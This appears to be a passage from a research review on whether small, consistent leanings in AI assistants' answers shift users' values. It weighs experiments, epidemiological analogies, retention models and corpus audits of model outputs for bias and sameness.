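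The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI to edit their posts. The average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the average bias from one round of edits. That multiplier depends on assumptions about how stubborn users are, and nobody has measured it in people. Even so, in the model the same edits could produce a large shift in one population and a small one in another, and a record of the edits alone wouldn't show which.

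AI models may influence how people speak even when no assistant is composing the sentences. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports that some words AI models overuse have become more common in unscripted spoken English. This overlap makes AI influence plausible but does not prove it, and people can pick up a word without adopting any value.

### Geoffrey Rose and the shifted population

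Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes that are hard to see in individual cases. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) distinguishes why particular people get a disease from why a population has as much of it as it does. If everyone has the same exposure, comparing the sick with the healthy can show who is more susceptible, but not that the exposure is a cause. For example, high blood pressure was common among middle-aged civil servants in London and absent among Kenyan nomads, although blood pressure varied about as much from person to person in both groups. A study of only the Londoners could have explained why some had higher blood pressure than others without finding out why the whole group had higher blood pressure than the nomads.

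Marmot (2001) applies the argument to smoking in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. If everyone in a population smoked the same amount, researchers studying only that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Even where people's habits differ, a major cause may explain little about who falls ill. Among British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, but 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

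An assistant with the same tilt for everyone exposes all its users to the same influence. Comparing those users with one another might identify the most impressionable ones, but to find the tilt's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with people who used another assistant or none.

Rose's argument also explains why a small shift can matter when it affects everyone. Suppose a value priority follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in a population of a million, and the whole curve moves up by 0.1 standard deviations. The share of people above the old midpoint rises from 50% to 54%, which is about 40,000 more people. The share more than one standard deviation above the old midpoint rises from 15.9% to 18.4%, which is about 25,000 more.

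The 40,000 people who crossed the midpoint each moved only slightly, and all of them started within a tenth of a standard deviation of it. Crossing it matters only if it changes something they do, such as how they vote or whether they accept a job in another city. The same shift would not change the decision of someone who was already sure to take the job.

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, which isn't always true. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, an analysis of surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that as average body mass rose, the thinnest women gained very little and the heaviest gained more, so the spread widened. If a tilt toward career likewise mainly moved people who already put career first, the average could rise by 0.1 standard deviations with almost no one crossing the midpoint.

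### Do small effects add up?

The psychologist Robert Abelson gave a baseball example that is often used to defend small effects. A player's batting average explains only about 0.3% of the variation in the outcome of a single turn at bat, but over a season good and bad luck largely cancel and skill becomes decisive. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a paper on interpreting effect sizes, cites the example in arguing that small effects can matter if they accumulate systematically over time or affect large populations.

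Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that the baseball case is unusual. Abelson was predicting batting results from batting averages, which are the same thing measured over different periods, so there were no other lasting causes to account for. Most psychological outcomes have several lasting causes. In one of their examples, extraversion explains 0.36% of the variation in what people spend on one season's holiday shopping. If every other influence were random from year to year, extraversion would eventually explain all the lasting differences in spending. If income is included and half of its influence is stable, extraversion explains only about 6%. An effect that varies from one occasion to the next may even explain less in the long run than it did at first.

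This result is about how much of the difference *between* people a cause explains. A tilt that moved every user equally would explain none of the differences between users but would still shift their average, as in the smoking example. Berggren and Flake make a related distinction for aspirin, which explains very little of who has a heart attack but reduced the risk in one study from 1.71% to 0.93%. Their calculation therefore weakens the analogy with baseball but doesn't rule out a shift in the average.

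Their other objection applies directly to diffuse influence, because an effect may fade or provoke a reaction against it. People may stop noticing a phrase they have read many times, or discount advice that always leans the same way. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* reports such a reversal for "delve", a word associated with AI, whose use fell back very quickly. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in value priorities after conversations with language models, but describe it as temporary. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, conclude that anyone claiming a small effect matters at scale or over time must provide evidence, or at least reasoning that a test could prove wrong.

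The same standard applies to the shrinking-spread calculation. It shows how much variety a 2% pull could remove if every pull lasted, but it is not evidence that the pulls do last. Anyone who relies on it still needs measurements of the same people over time.

### Why one model's errors are less likely to cancel

Small influences from many independent sources tend to offset one another. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different friend about a job offer, and each friend leans toward career or the relationship by a random amount, typically two points on the 100-point scale. The average lean across all 10,000 conversations would typically be about 0.02 points. If they all instead ask one assistant that leans two points toward career, the average lean is two points.

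Asking several assistants would make errors cancel out again only if the assistants' errors were independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that level, averaging all three models reduces random variation about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research.

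The contrast may overstate how much the models share a bias. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without favouring either outcome. Still, other studies have also found signs of dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so using better models may not make the mistakes more varied. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made the outcomes of different systems more alike. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

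People's errors don't cancel completely either. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Friends who grew up in one culture might all lean toward career too, and an assistant that leaned less would then reduce the total influence toward career. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. By the same reasoning, a developer who discovers a tilt toward career can correct it for everyone at once, which no one could do with 10,000 friends.

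Errors that models share also don't necessarily spread to the people who consult them. Spiro tested whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved toward the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, beyond what new information would explain. Across 179 questions, he found no significant effect. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, which gave them little reason to defer.

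### Why not average the benchmark scores?

A benchmark produces thousands of scores, and averaging them should reveal a slight tilt that a single score misses, provided that the scorer measures the right dimension and compares the average with a stated reference.

Benchmarks of manipulative tactics fail the first condition. If the judge looks for guilt trips and false urgency, a career-first answer scores zero, and averaging 4,900 such scores still gives zero. The scorer would have to record which consideration came first or how much space each received. Asking the model for its opinion is not a dependable substitute. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.41, between the opinions that models expressed directly and the direction in which they edited other people's posts. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion but tended to edit posts against it.

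A figure of 52% shows a tilt only when compared with a reference. Tsirtsis and colleagues could use each author's original post, but for advice about a job offer, researchers have to choose a comparison, such as another model, a group of human advisers, or an even split between the two topics. Each choice reflects a view of what neutral advice would be. If the judge is a language model with the same lean as the assistant, it may also score that lean as neutral, and averaging its scores would not remove the error.

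Averaging the scores of individual answers doesn't show whether the answers are too similar to one another. A thousand answers that all recommend a six-month trial could get the same average scores for balance and helpfulness as a thousand that recommend a dozen different arrangements, because each answer is scored without reference to the others. No individual answer would deserve a lower score just because many others made the same recommendation. A researcher who already suspected that the six-month trial was recommended too often could count how often it appears, but would then be studying the whole collection of answers.

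When the effect arises in people, researchers can't recover it by combining the scores of single conversations. In the network model, the same edits shifted the population's opinions by 4.7 times the edits' own bias when people gave little weight to their original opinions, and by about 0.6 times that bias when people gave them more weight. A perfect record of the edits would be identical in both populations, so researchers would have to measure the people.

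## Do ordinary answers shift what people value, and does the shift last?

Researchers can measure a shift directly by asking people about their values before and after they use an assistant. Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary answers, because their assistants had no position to promote. The other relevant experiments either measured attitudes instead of value priorities or used an assistant that argued for a position.

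### Value priorities after a ten-minute conversation

Rahman and colleagues asked 200 adults in the United States to advise a stranger on three dilemmas. The dilemmas came from Reddit posts, and each set a person's own interests against obligations to others. One was the job offer in another city. In a second, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law to preserve the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability had signed a lease two hours away. After writing at least 30 words of advice on each dilemma, participants answered 19 items of the PVQ-RR, a different third of the questionnaire each time.

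AI appeared only in the middle round. In that round, 150 participants talked with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 with each, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. All three models had the same instructions to act as a thinking partner and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main things to weigh. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had compiled from the three models' outputs. It restated considerations already in the dilemma.

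Right after the middle round, all three conversation groups had moved toward personal focus compared with the readers. The intervals below are calculated from the statistics in the paper.

| Shift toward personal focus, compared with readers | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the questionnaire's scale | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Standardized effect (d) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
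| Approximate 95% interval for d | 0.20 to 0.82 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 0.06 to 0.68 |

A standardized effect (d) is a difference between groups divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.46 would move someone from the middle of the group past about 18% of the other members. Rahman and colleagues note that effects of this size are typical of experiments that try to change people's values by naming or challenging them.

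Most of the shift came from Self-Enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Scores for Self-Transcendence, which includes caring for others, fell after they were corrected for participants' average rating across all items. The correction produced most of that drop, because the average rating had risen while raw Self-Transcendence scores barely changed. Participants described themselves as more ambitious and about as caring as before.

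### What groups of 50 can establish

The intervals are wide. Gemini's runs from a shift too small to matter for most purposes to one larger than the ChatGPT estimate. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 50 people per group, a group's difference from the readers had to exceed about 0.31 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true shift were 0.2, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in four, and every significant estimate would be too high.

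The agreement among the three models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Rahman and colleagues compared all three with the same 50 readers. If those readers happened to move toward personal focus less than a typical group would, all three measured differences would be too large.

A larger sample would not settle what caused the shift, because the study compared people who talked with a model to people who read a model's text, not to people who used no AI. The conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer on the middle round and could raise considerations that the fixed text left out. Ten minutes of discussing the dilemma with a friend, or writing about it alone, might have produced the same shift. To attribute the shift to the models, researchers would need a group that spent equal time deliberating without one.

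The researchers also did not count how much space the models gave to career and to the partner, so nobody knows whether selective emphasis caused the shift. They suggest that its direction comes from the models' known lean toward the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations. This explanation fits the result, but they did not test it. Participants reused words from their conversations in their advice, but the amount a person reused did not explain how far that person's values moved. The researchers did not score which course of action the advice favoured, so the shift in priorities may not have changed anyone's recommendation.

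### The shift had receded by the next task

In the last round, participants advised on a new dilemma without AI. The differences between the conversation groups and the readers had shrunk to between −0.07 and 0.10 standard deviations, and none was significant.

Between the second and third questionnaires, the conversation groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the readers rose by 0.11, so the readers account for roughly a third of the closing of the gap. All four groups ended the session somewhat further toward the personal side than they began. Advising on several dilemmas in a row may push people that way by itself, and the conversation may have made the same shift happen sooner.

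The sample is also too small to show a complete return. Each final difference has a margin of error of about 0.31 standard deviations in either direction. The data rule out a lasting shift as large as the ChatGPT group's first one, but the study could easily have missed a lasting shift of 0.1 or 0.2.

By the last round, members of the ChatGPT and Gemini groups varied less around their group's average than they had at the start, relative to the readers, in how strongly they ranked some values above others. The researchers detected no similar narrowing in which values people ranked highest. About half of the relative narrowing came from the readers, who had grown more varied. Measuring spread takes more people than measuring averages, so this result is less certain than the mean shift.

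Participants' ratings of the assistants on seven qualities, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, did not predict how much their priorities shifted to a statistically significant degree. Together, the ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift. A developer who surveyed users about their satisfaction would probably have learned little about how their priorities had changed.

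### Accurate summaries and political opinions

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes in an experiment about ten times as large. The researchers sampled 1,912 people to match the US population on several characteristics. Participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, a five-day stoppage by 65,000 workers, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for curricula that covered the histories of people of colour.

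Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the researchers had told only to write as a historian and teacher. Two further groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote when prompted to take a liberal or a conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

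| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion by an average of a tenth of a point, the same as if one reader in ten had moved a full point and the rest had not moved. No one had asked for a liberal slant, but the default summaries had about half the effect of text deliberately written with a liberal slant. This is the clearest experimental evidence that accurate answers with an unrequested slant can change attitudes.

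But the effect is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the default effect runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect. The liberal slant had a significant effect in all three groups. Effects are harder to detect in smaller subgroups, so these results don't contradict the overall average, but they make it less certain.

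Wikipedia is also only one possible reference, and a different text could have given a larger or smaller difference. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended toward liberal framing in summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even without the instruction to write as a historian. Shu and colleagues measured opinions only once, immediately after reading, and did not measure participants' broader values.

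### People who resist

People respond differently to a chatbot's slant. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour lower spending, one framed them to favour higher spending, and one was neutral. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But about a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring lower spending held more firmly to their original position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring higher spending.

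Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory. They excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, some because of connection errors and others because they sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey. But if the pattern holds, the average understates how much people change, because opposite shifts partly cancel. People would also become more different from one another rather than homogenized.

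Open disagreement seems to move people very little. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had participants debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a model that began by opposing their view, while a control group read an opposing statement. Across the 266 participants, opinions barely shifted. The model's stated position changed more, moving toward the participant's. An assistant that accommodates its users this way might reinforce what each already thinks instead of drawing them all toward one answer.

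If people resist influence most where their views are settled, these results fit with the larger shift that Rahman and colleagues found. Few people have a settled view on whether a stranger should move to another city. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same assistant both questions on which people have settled views and questions on which they don't.

### Writing with a biased assistant

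An assistant can also influence people while they write. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which people wrote with help from a model configured to favour one side of a debate. The participants' text leaned toward the model's side, and so did the attitudes they reported afterwards.

Several of the same researchers later tested autocomplete suggestions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons while an AI assistant suggested text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward that side. According to Scientific American, this was true even of participants who used none of the suggested text.

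Because attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, seeing the suggestions must have been enough to cause at least some of the effect. Accepting a biased sentence could also change a writer's mind, since people sometimes infer what they believe from what they have just written, but these people had accepted no sentences to infer anything from. Still, the suggestions moved attitudes more when they appeared interactively than when participants read them as fixed text, which agrees with the difference Rahman and colleagues found between talking and reading.

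Most participants did not notice the influence, and warning them did not reduce it. Warnings have worked in other studies. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that stressing how often an AI was wrong made people less likely to follow its mistaken recommendations in a medical task and less likely to pick up its biases. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw a model as politically biased were harder to persuade.

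The difference may arise because a medical recommendation can be wrong, so a warned person can check it, while a suggestion about the death penalty has no correct answer to check it against. A warning about diffuse influence would be even harder to act on, because the sentence that emphasizes career slightly more is true and may suit the person who asked.

These experiments show that people can absorb a bias without being given an argument and without noticing it. They do not show how biased ordinary autocomplete is, because the bias in the experiments was deliberate and consistent.

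### Did moral judgments stay changed for two weeks?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) claims the most durable effect. The researchers asked 53 people, most of them students in Hong Kong, to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, they discussed the act itself, and for the other four, they discussed a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

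The chatbot that discussed the acts had instructions to change people's minds. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The experiment therefore tested deliberate persuasion, and it measured judgments of particular acts, which are closer to attitudes than to value priorities.

| Average rating | First | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
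|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report very large standardized effects, up to about 2. They divide the change by the narrow spread among ratings that all began on one side of the scale. In their pilot study, people's ratings of each act had standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.8 points. Relative to that spread, the immediate changes were about half a standard deviation toward strictness and a fifth of one toward leniency.

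The bigger problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first ratings to give less extreme second ones. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction that chance would have moved them anyway. This effect can't be seen in the table's average for the neutral conversations, because that average combines high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise.

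The researchers checked for regression to the mean by splitting the ratings from neutral conversations into those that began above 5 and those that began below. They compared each group with ratings that began on the same side and that the chatbot had tried to change. Between the first and second rating, the ones the chatbot had tried to change moved and the matched controls did not. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and marginal for leniency (p = 0.045). This supports an immediate effect, but people had rated the same act five minutes earlier and may have remembered their number, which would hide regression in the controls.

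The check on the two-week result is less convincing. From the second rating to the follow-up, the controls that had begun above 5 fell significantly, while the persuaded ratings held steady. Teng and colleagues attribute the controls' fall to regression and conclude that persuasion lasted. But if the persuaded ratings dropped at once and the controls dropped later, the gap between them was closing, as it would if the effect were fading. Comparing the persuaded ratings with their matched controls on total change from first rating to follow-up would settle the matter, but Teng and colleagues do not make that comparison.

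A rough calculation shows what regression could do alone. Under regression, the expected follow-up rating is:

average rating + r × (first rating − average rating)

Here r is the correlation between ratings made two weeks apart with nothing happening in between, and the average is taken from the neutral-conversation ratings. Regression to the mean would explain the whole fall from 7.48 to 6.81 if r were about 0.65, which is plausible for a single rating of a single act. It would explain the whole rise from 3.19 to 4.67 only if r were about 0.33, which would mean that people's moral ratings were very unstable. A lasting effect toward strictness is therefore more credible than one toward leniency, but the evidence for it comes from only 26 people.

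Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from these ratings that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but a person can recognize persuasion and still like the persuader.

### Other evidence on how long effects last

Large experiments on deliberate persuasion have found longer-lived effects. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion by conversational models, and Wise and colleagues report that some of the effects persisted weeks later. The strongest effects came from prompts that made the models pack their replies with information. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that extended conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

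Both kinds of conversation gave people arguments and facts about one subject, which they could remember and use again. An extra sentence about salary gives the reader much less to remember. How long persuasion through argument lasts may therefore be a poor guide to how long a shift caused by emphasis lasts.

Deliberate effort can change people's value priorities for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv that aimed to make people care more about others and still had detectable effects four weeks later. By contrast, Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's conformity to others' opinions disappeared within about three days. Rahman and colleagues attribute the rapid fading in their own study to accessibility. A recent conversation brings some considerations to mind, and these influence the next judgment but matter less as time passes.

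On that account, the influence would be greatest while the person is deciding, when even a brief shift can matter. Whether the population's values move over time depends instead on how much of the shift remains when the next conversation begins.

### When small pushes add up

Suppose that an assistant's answers push a person's priorities by the same small amount each week, and that some fraction of the existing effect survives from one week to the next:

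this week's effect = r × last week's effect + p

Here p is the weekly push and r is the fraction retained. The effect stops growing when each week's loss equals the new push. Setting this week's effect equal to last week's gives the level at which it settles:

p / (1 − r)

With a push of 0.02 standard deviations, the outcome depends almost entirely on retention.

| Retained from week to week | Effect after one year | Level at which it settles |
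|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 98% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.04 | Never settles |

At 50% retention, years of use would leave a shift that hardly any study could detect. At 98%, the average person would end up at a point that only about 16% of people had reached before. The push from a single week is the same in both cases and far too small to detect.

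The value of 0.02 is only an illustration, but existing evidence does not rule it out. The immediate shifts that Rahman and colleagues measured averaged about 0.45 standard deviations. If a twentieth of such a shift outlasted the session, the remaining shift would be about 0.02, which is too small to detect with groups of 50.

An effect can last for weeks without accumulating much. If a third of an effect remains after four weeks, and it fades at a constant rate, about 76% survives each week. If each week then adds 0.02, the total levels off at about 0.08. A significant effect at a one-month follow-up is therefore weak evidence of a large eventual shift.

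But the rate of fading may not be constant, in which case a short follow-up could mislead in the other direction. Suppose nine-tenths of each push disappears within a week and the remaining tenth never fades. A researcher who measured people after one week would find 10% retention, and the formula would predict a final level of 0.022 standard deviations. The parts that never fade, however, would add up to about 0.1 standard deviations in a year and 1.0 in ten years.

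The push may also change. It would shrink if people learned to discount the advice, or if the assistant adapted to their views, as the model did in Jiang and colleagues' debates. It could grow if people trusted the assistant more or consulted it about more parts of their lives. Developers also replace models often, and a new version might push in the opposite direction.

Some evidence on repeated exposure comes from studies of judgments other than values. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased. Wise and colleagues, describing this work, note that accurate systems made people more accurate. The study shows that people can learn a bias from an AI through repetition, but it doesn't show that their value priorities would change in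 the same way or stay changed. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a longitudinal randomized trial of extended chatbot use, but they studied its psychosocial effects rather than its effects on values.

In a press release about the historical summaries, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, one of the researchers says that the modest effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. In the accumulation model, that depends on the fraction of the shift that people retain while the exposure continues. Each experiment on values or attitudes described above measured the effect of a single session, and only a few followed people afterwards. Retention after one exposure may not be the right number to use, since repetition could make a shift harder to lose or easier to ignore. Without knowing the fraction retained during continued exposure, we can't tell whether the same weekly push would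 eventually produce a shift of 0.04 standard deviations or 1.0.

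## What can large collections of outputs and conversations show?

The size of the weekly push depends partly on what assistants tell people, and researchers can study far more answers than volunteers. A corpus audit analyses many model outputs together to look for patterns that no single output shows. It could establish whether answers about job offers usually put career first, or whether nearly all recommend the same compromise. Researchers have applied similar methods to people's writing, including their messages to chatbots, to look for signs that people are becoming more alike.

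### How to audit a collection of answers

An auditor first collects questions that resemble the ones people ask. Questions about the job offer should vary in wording and in details such as the size of the raise and the length of the relationship. The auditor then decides what to record in each answer, such as which considerations appear, in what order and at what length. Here is one invented answer, coded sentence by sentence.

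| Sentence in the answer | Consideration | Side | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new job pays about a fifth more than your current one. | Salary | Career | 12 |
| The senior title would help you when you next apply for a job. | Advancement | Career | 13 |
| You would also learn how a larger company works. | Experience | Career | 9 |
| Openings at this level may be rare in your field. | Scarce opportunity | Career | 10 |
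| Your partner does not want to move, so ask what worries them most. | Partner's wishes | Relationship | 13 |
| Living apart can strain a relationship. | Closeness | Relationship | 6 |
| Your partner may also have friends and work they would hate to leave. | Partner's own life | Relationship | 13 |
| You could take the job for six months and visit at weekends. | Suggested resolution | Neither | 12 |

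For this answer, the auditor records that career comes first, that it takes 44 of the 76 words about either side (58%), and that the resolution is a six-month trial. None of this counts against the answer. The auditor codes many more answers in the same way, then calculates how often career comes first, its average share of the words, and how many different resolutions appear. Detecting a two-percentage-point tilt in which topic comes first takes thousands of transcripts.

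Some sentences are hard to code. The sentence about rare openings could be a fact about the labour market or mild pressure to accept. The mention of the partner's "friends and work" refers to a career, but not the asker's. Auditors need written rules for such cases, and a second coder to test whether others would apply them the same way. If a language model does the coding, people have to check a sample of its labels.

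Auditors also need something to compare the 58% with. They can reword the question so that a consistent adviser should treat both versions alike, then compare the answers, which avoids having to decide what the ideal answer would be. They can also compare a model's answers with another source, such as web pages or human respondents, or compare text from one period with text from another.

### Do answers lean toward one side?

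Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo used reworded questions to test chatbots on policies that trade off emissions against other goals. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asked about a new rule that would stop wind turbines during bird migration, reducing the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. When the staffer instead described the rule as an existing policy and asked whether to repeal it, the chatbot advised keeping it.

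The researchers wrote 24 base scenarios, combining four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented every version both as a new plan and as an existing one. Six chatbots produced 28,800 responses, which another model sorted into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear". The chatbots advised proceeding about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

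A reader who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to object to it, because keeping the turbine policy and declining to introduce it are both reasonable. The reader would have to compare the two answers to see that the answer depended on which option was already in place.

Anthropocene's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) overstates the effect when it reports that models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. As ScholarPeer explains, 7.5 is a ratio of odds. The average rate of "proceed" answers only about doubled, from 34% to 70%. Those averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66). The reported ratio may be higher because a ratio calculated within groups of similar questions is usually larger than one calculated from overall averages.

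The evidence is also narrower than it looks, since all 28,800 responses come from variations on four topics. The researchers saw no strong sign of the same bias in everyday advice. Of the recipes the models suggested, 36% were vegetarian and 4% vegan, and 21% of their home heating recommendations were heat pumps. These percentages don't reveal a lean in either direction without a reworded question to compare them with. The models did recommend electric cars about four times as often to users who said they had owned one, though the researchers call this result tentative. The models may have been flattering those users or may have inferred that an electric car suited them.

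A habit of saying no could produce some of the policy result. An adviser who prefers things as they are would answer no to both "Should we introduce this policy?" and "Should we repeal it?", but so would one who tends to say no to any question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that found both tendencies in models. They endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, and they also leaned toward "no" when the same dilemma logically called for "yes". Asking "Should we keep this policy?" would help separate the two, because a preference for the existing policy would then produce a yes.

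The lean toward the status quo may not be a fault. Changing a policy has drawbacks of its own, and a government may have weighed the existing policy carefully before adopting it. According to Anthropocene, the researchers don't want developers to remove the bias altogether, since caution helps in some settings. Attachment to the status quo belongs to Conservation in Schwartz's circle, so years of such advice might strengthen Conservation values in the people who receive it. The audit measured only the advice, not its effect on those people.

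AI developers also compare answers to paired questions, mainly to look for political bias. Anthropic has reported such tests for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. It sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether the responses differ. According to Fortune (2025), the company wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) adds that the scoring also covers how well a reply engages with opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses to answer. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

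The choice of grader affects the result. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the replies, then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. A grader that looks only at tone would miss a model that writes a speech for one side but politely avoids writing one for the other.

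OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test built from open-ended questions of the kind people ask in ordinary use. The Decoder reports that the test had about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal through neutral to conservative. GPT-5 generally stayed neutral. Any bias appeared mostly in response to emotionally charged prompts, and strongly liberal ones drew more of it than conservative ones. OpenAI excluded answers that relied on web search.

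These tests can detect leans that are not visible in single conversations, but passing one does not rule out diffuse value influence. An assistant could write equally good arguments for taking the job and for staying with the partner, and still put career first whenever someone asks what to consider without stating a preference. OpenAI's neutral prompts come closer to that situation, but they cover political and cultural topics rather than private decisions. The tests also do not measure how similar a model's answers are to one another.

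### Are the answers too alike?

Measuring sameness requires a way to count how many different things a collection of answers contains. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, adapted one from ecology, where researchers use it to measure the diversity of species. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, in 200 different ways per topic. A language model then broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million individual claims, and a second program grouped claims that had the same meaning. From each group's share of the total, p, the researchers calculated the effective number of different claims:

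effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Suppose an assistant suggests four resolutions to the job question. If it suggests each a quarter of the time, the effective number is 4. If it suggests the six-month trial 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the effective number is about 1.8. A simple count would be 4 in both cases, even though most people in the second case get the same advice.

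A fair comparison also depends on how completely each source has been sampled. A thousand claims may cover everything a repetitive model produces but miss many of a varied model's rarer claims, so samples of equal size would make the two look more similar than they are. Wright and colleagues estimated how complete each sample was from the number of claims that appeared only once or twice, then cut the samples down until they were equally complete for all the models.

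By this measure, newer models were generally more varied than older ones. Diversity rose in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families between late 2022 and 2025, with the largest single steps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5, though the Qwen family was an exception. This contradicts the common assumption that model outputs are uniformly repetitive and not improving. But every model was less varied than the top pages (up to 40) from a Google search on the same topic. The search pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied, and the true gap is probably larger, because the study sampled the web less completely than the models and could not correct for the difference.

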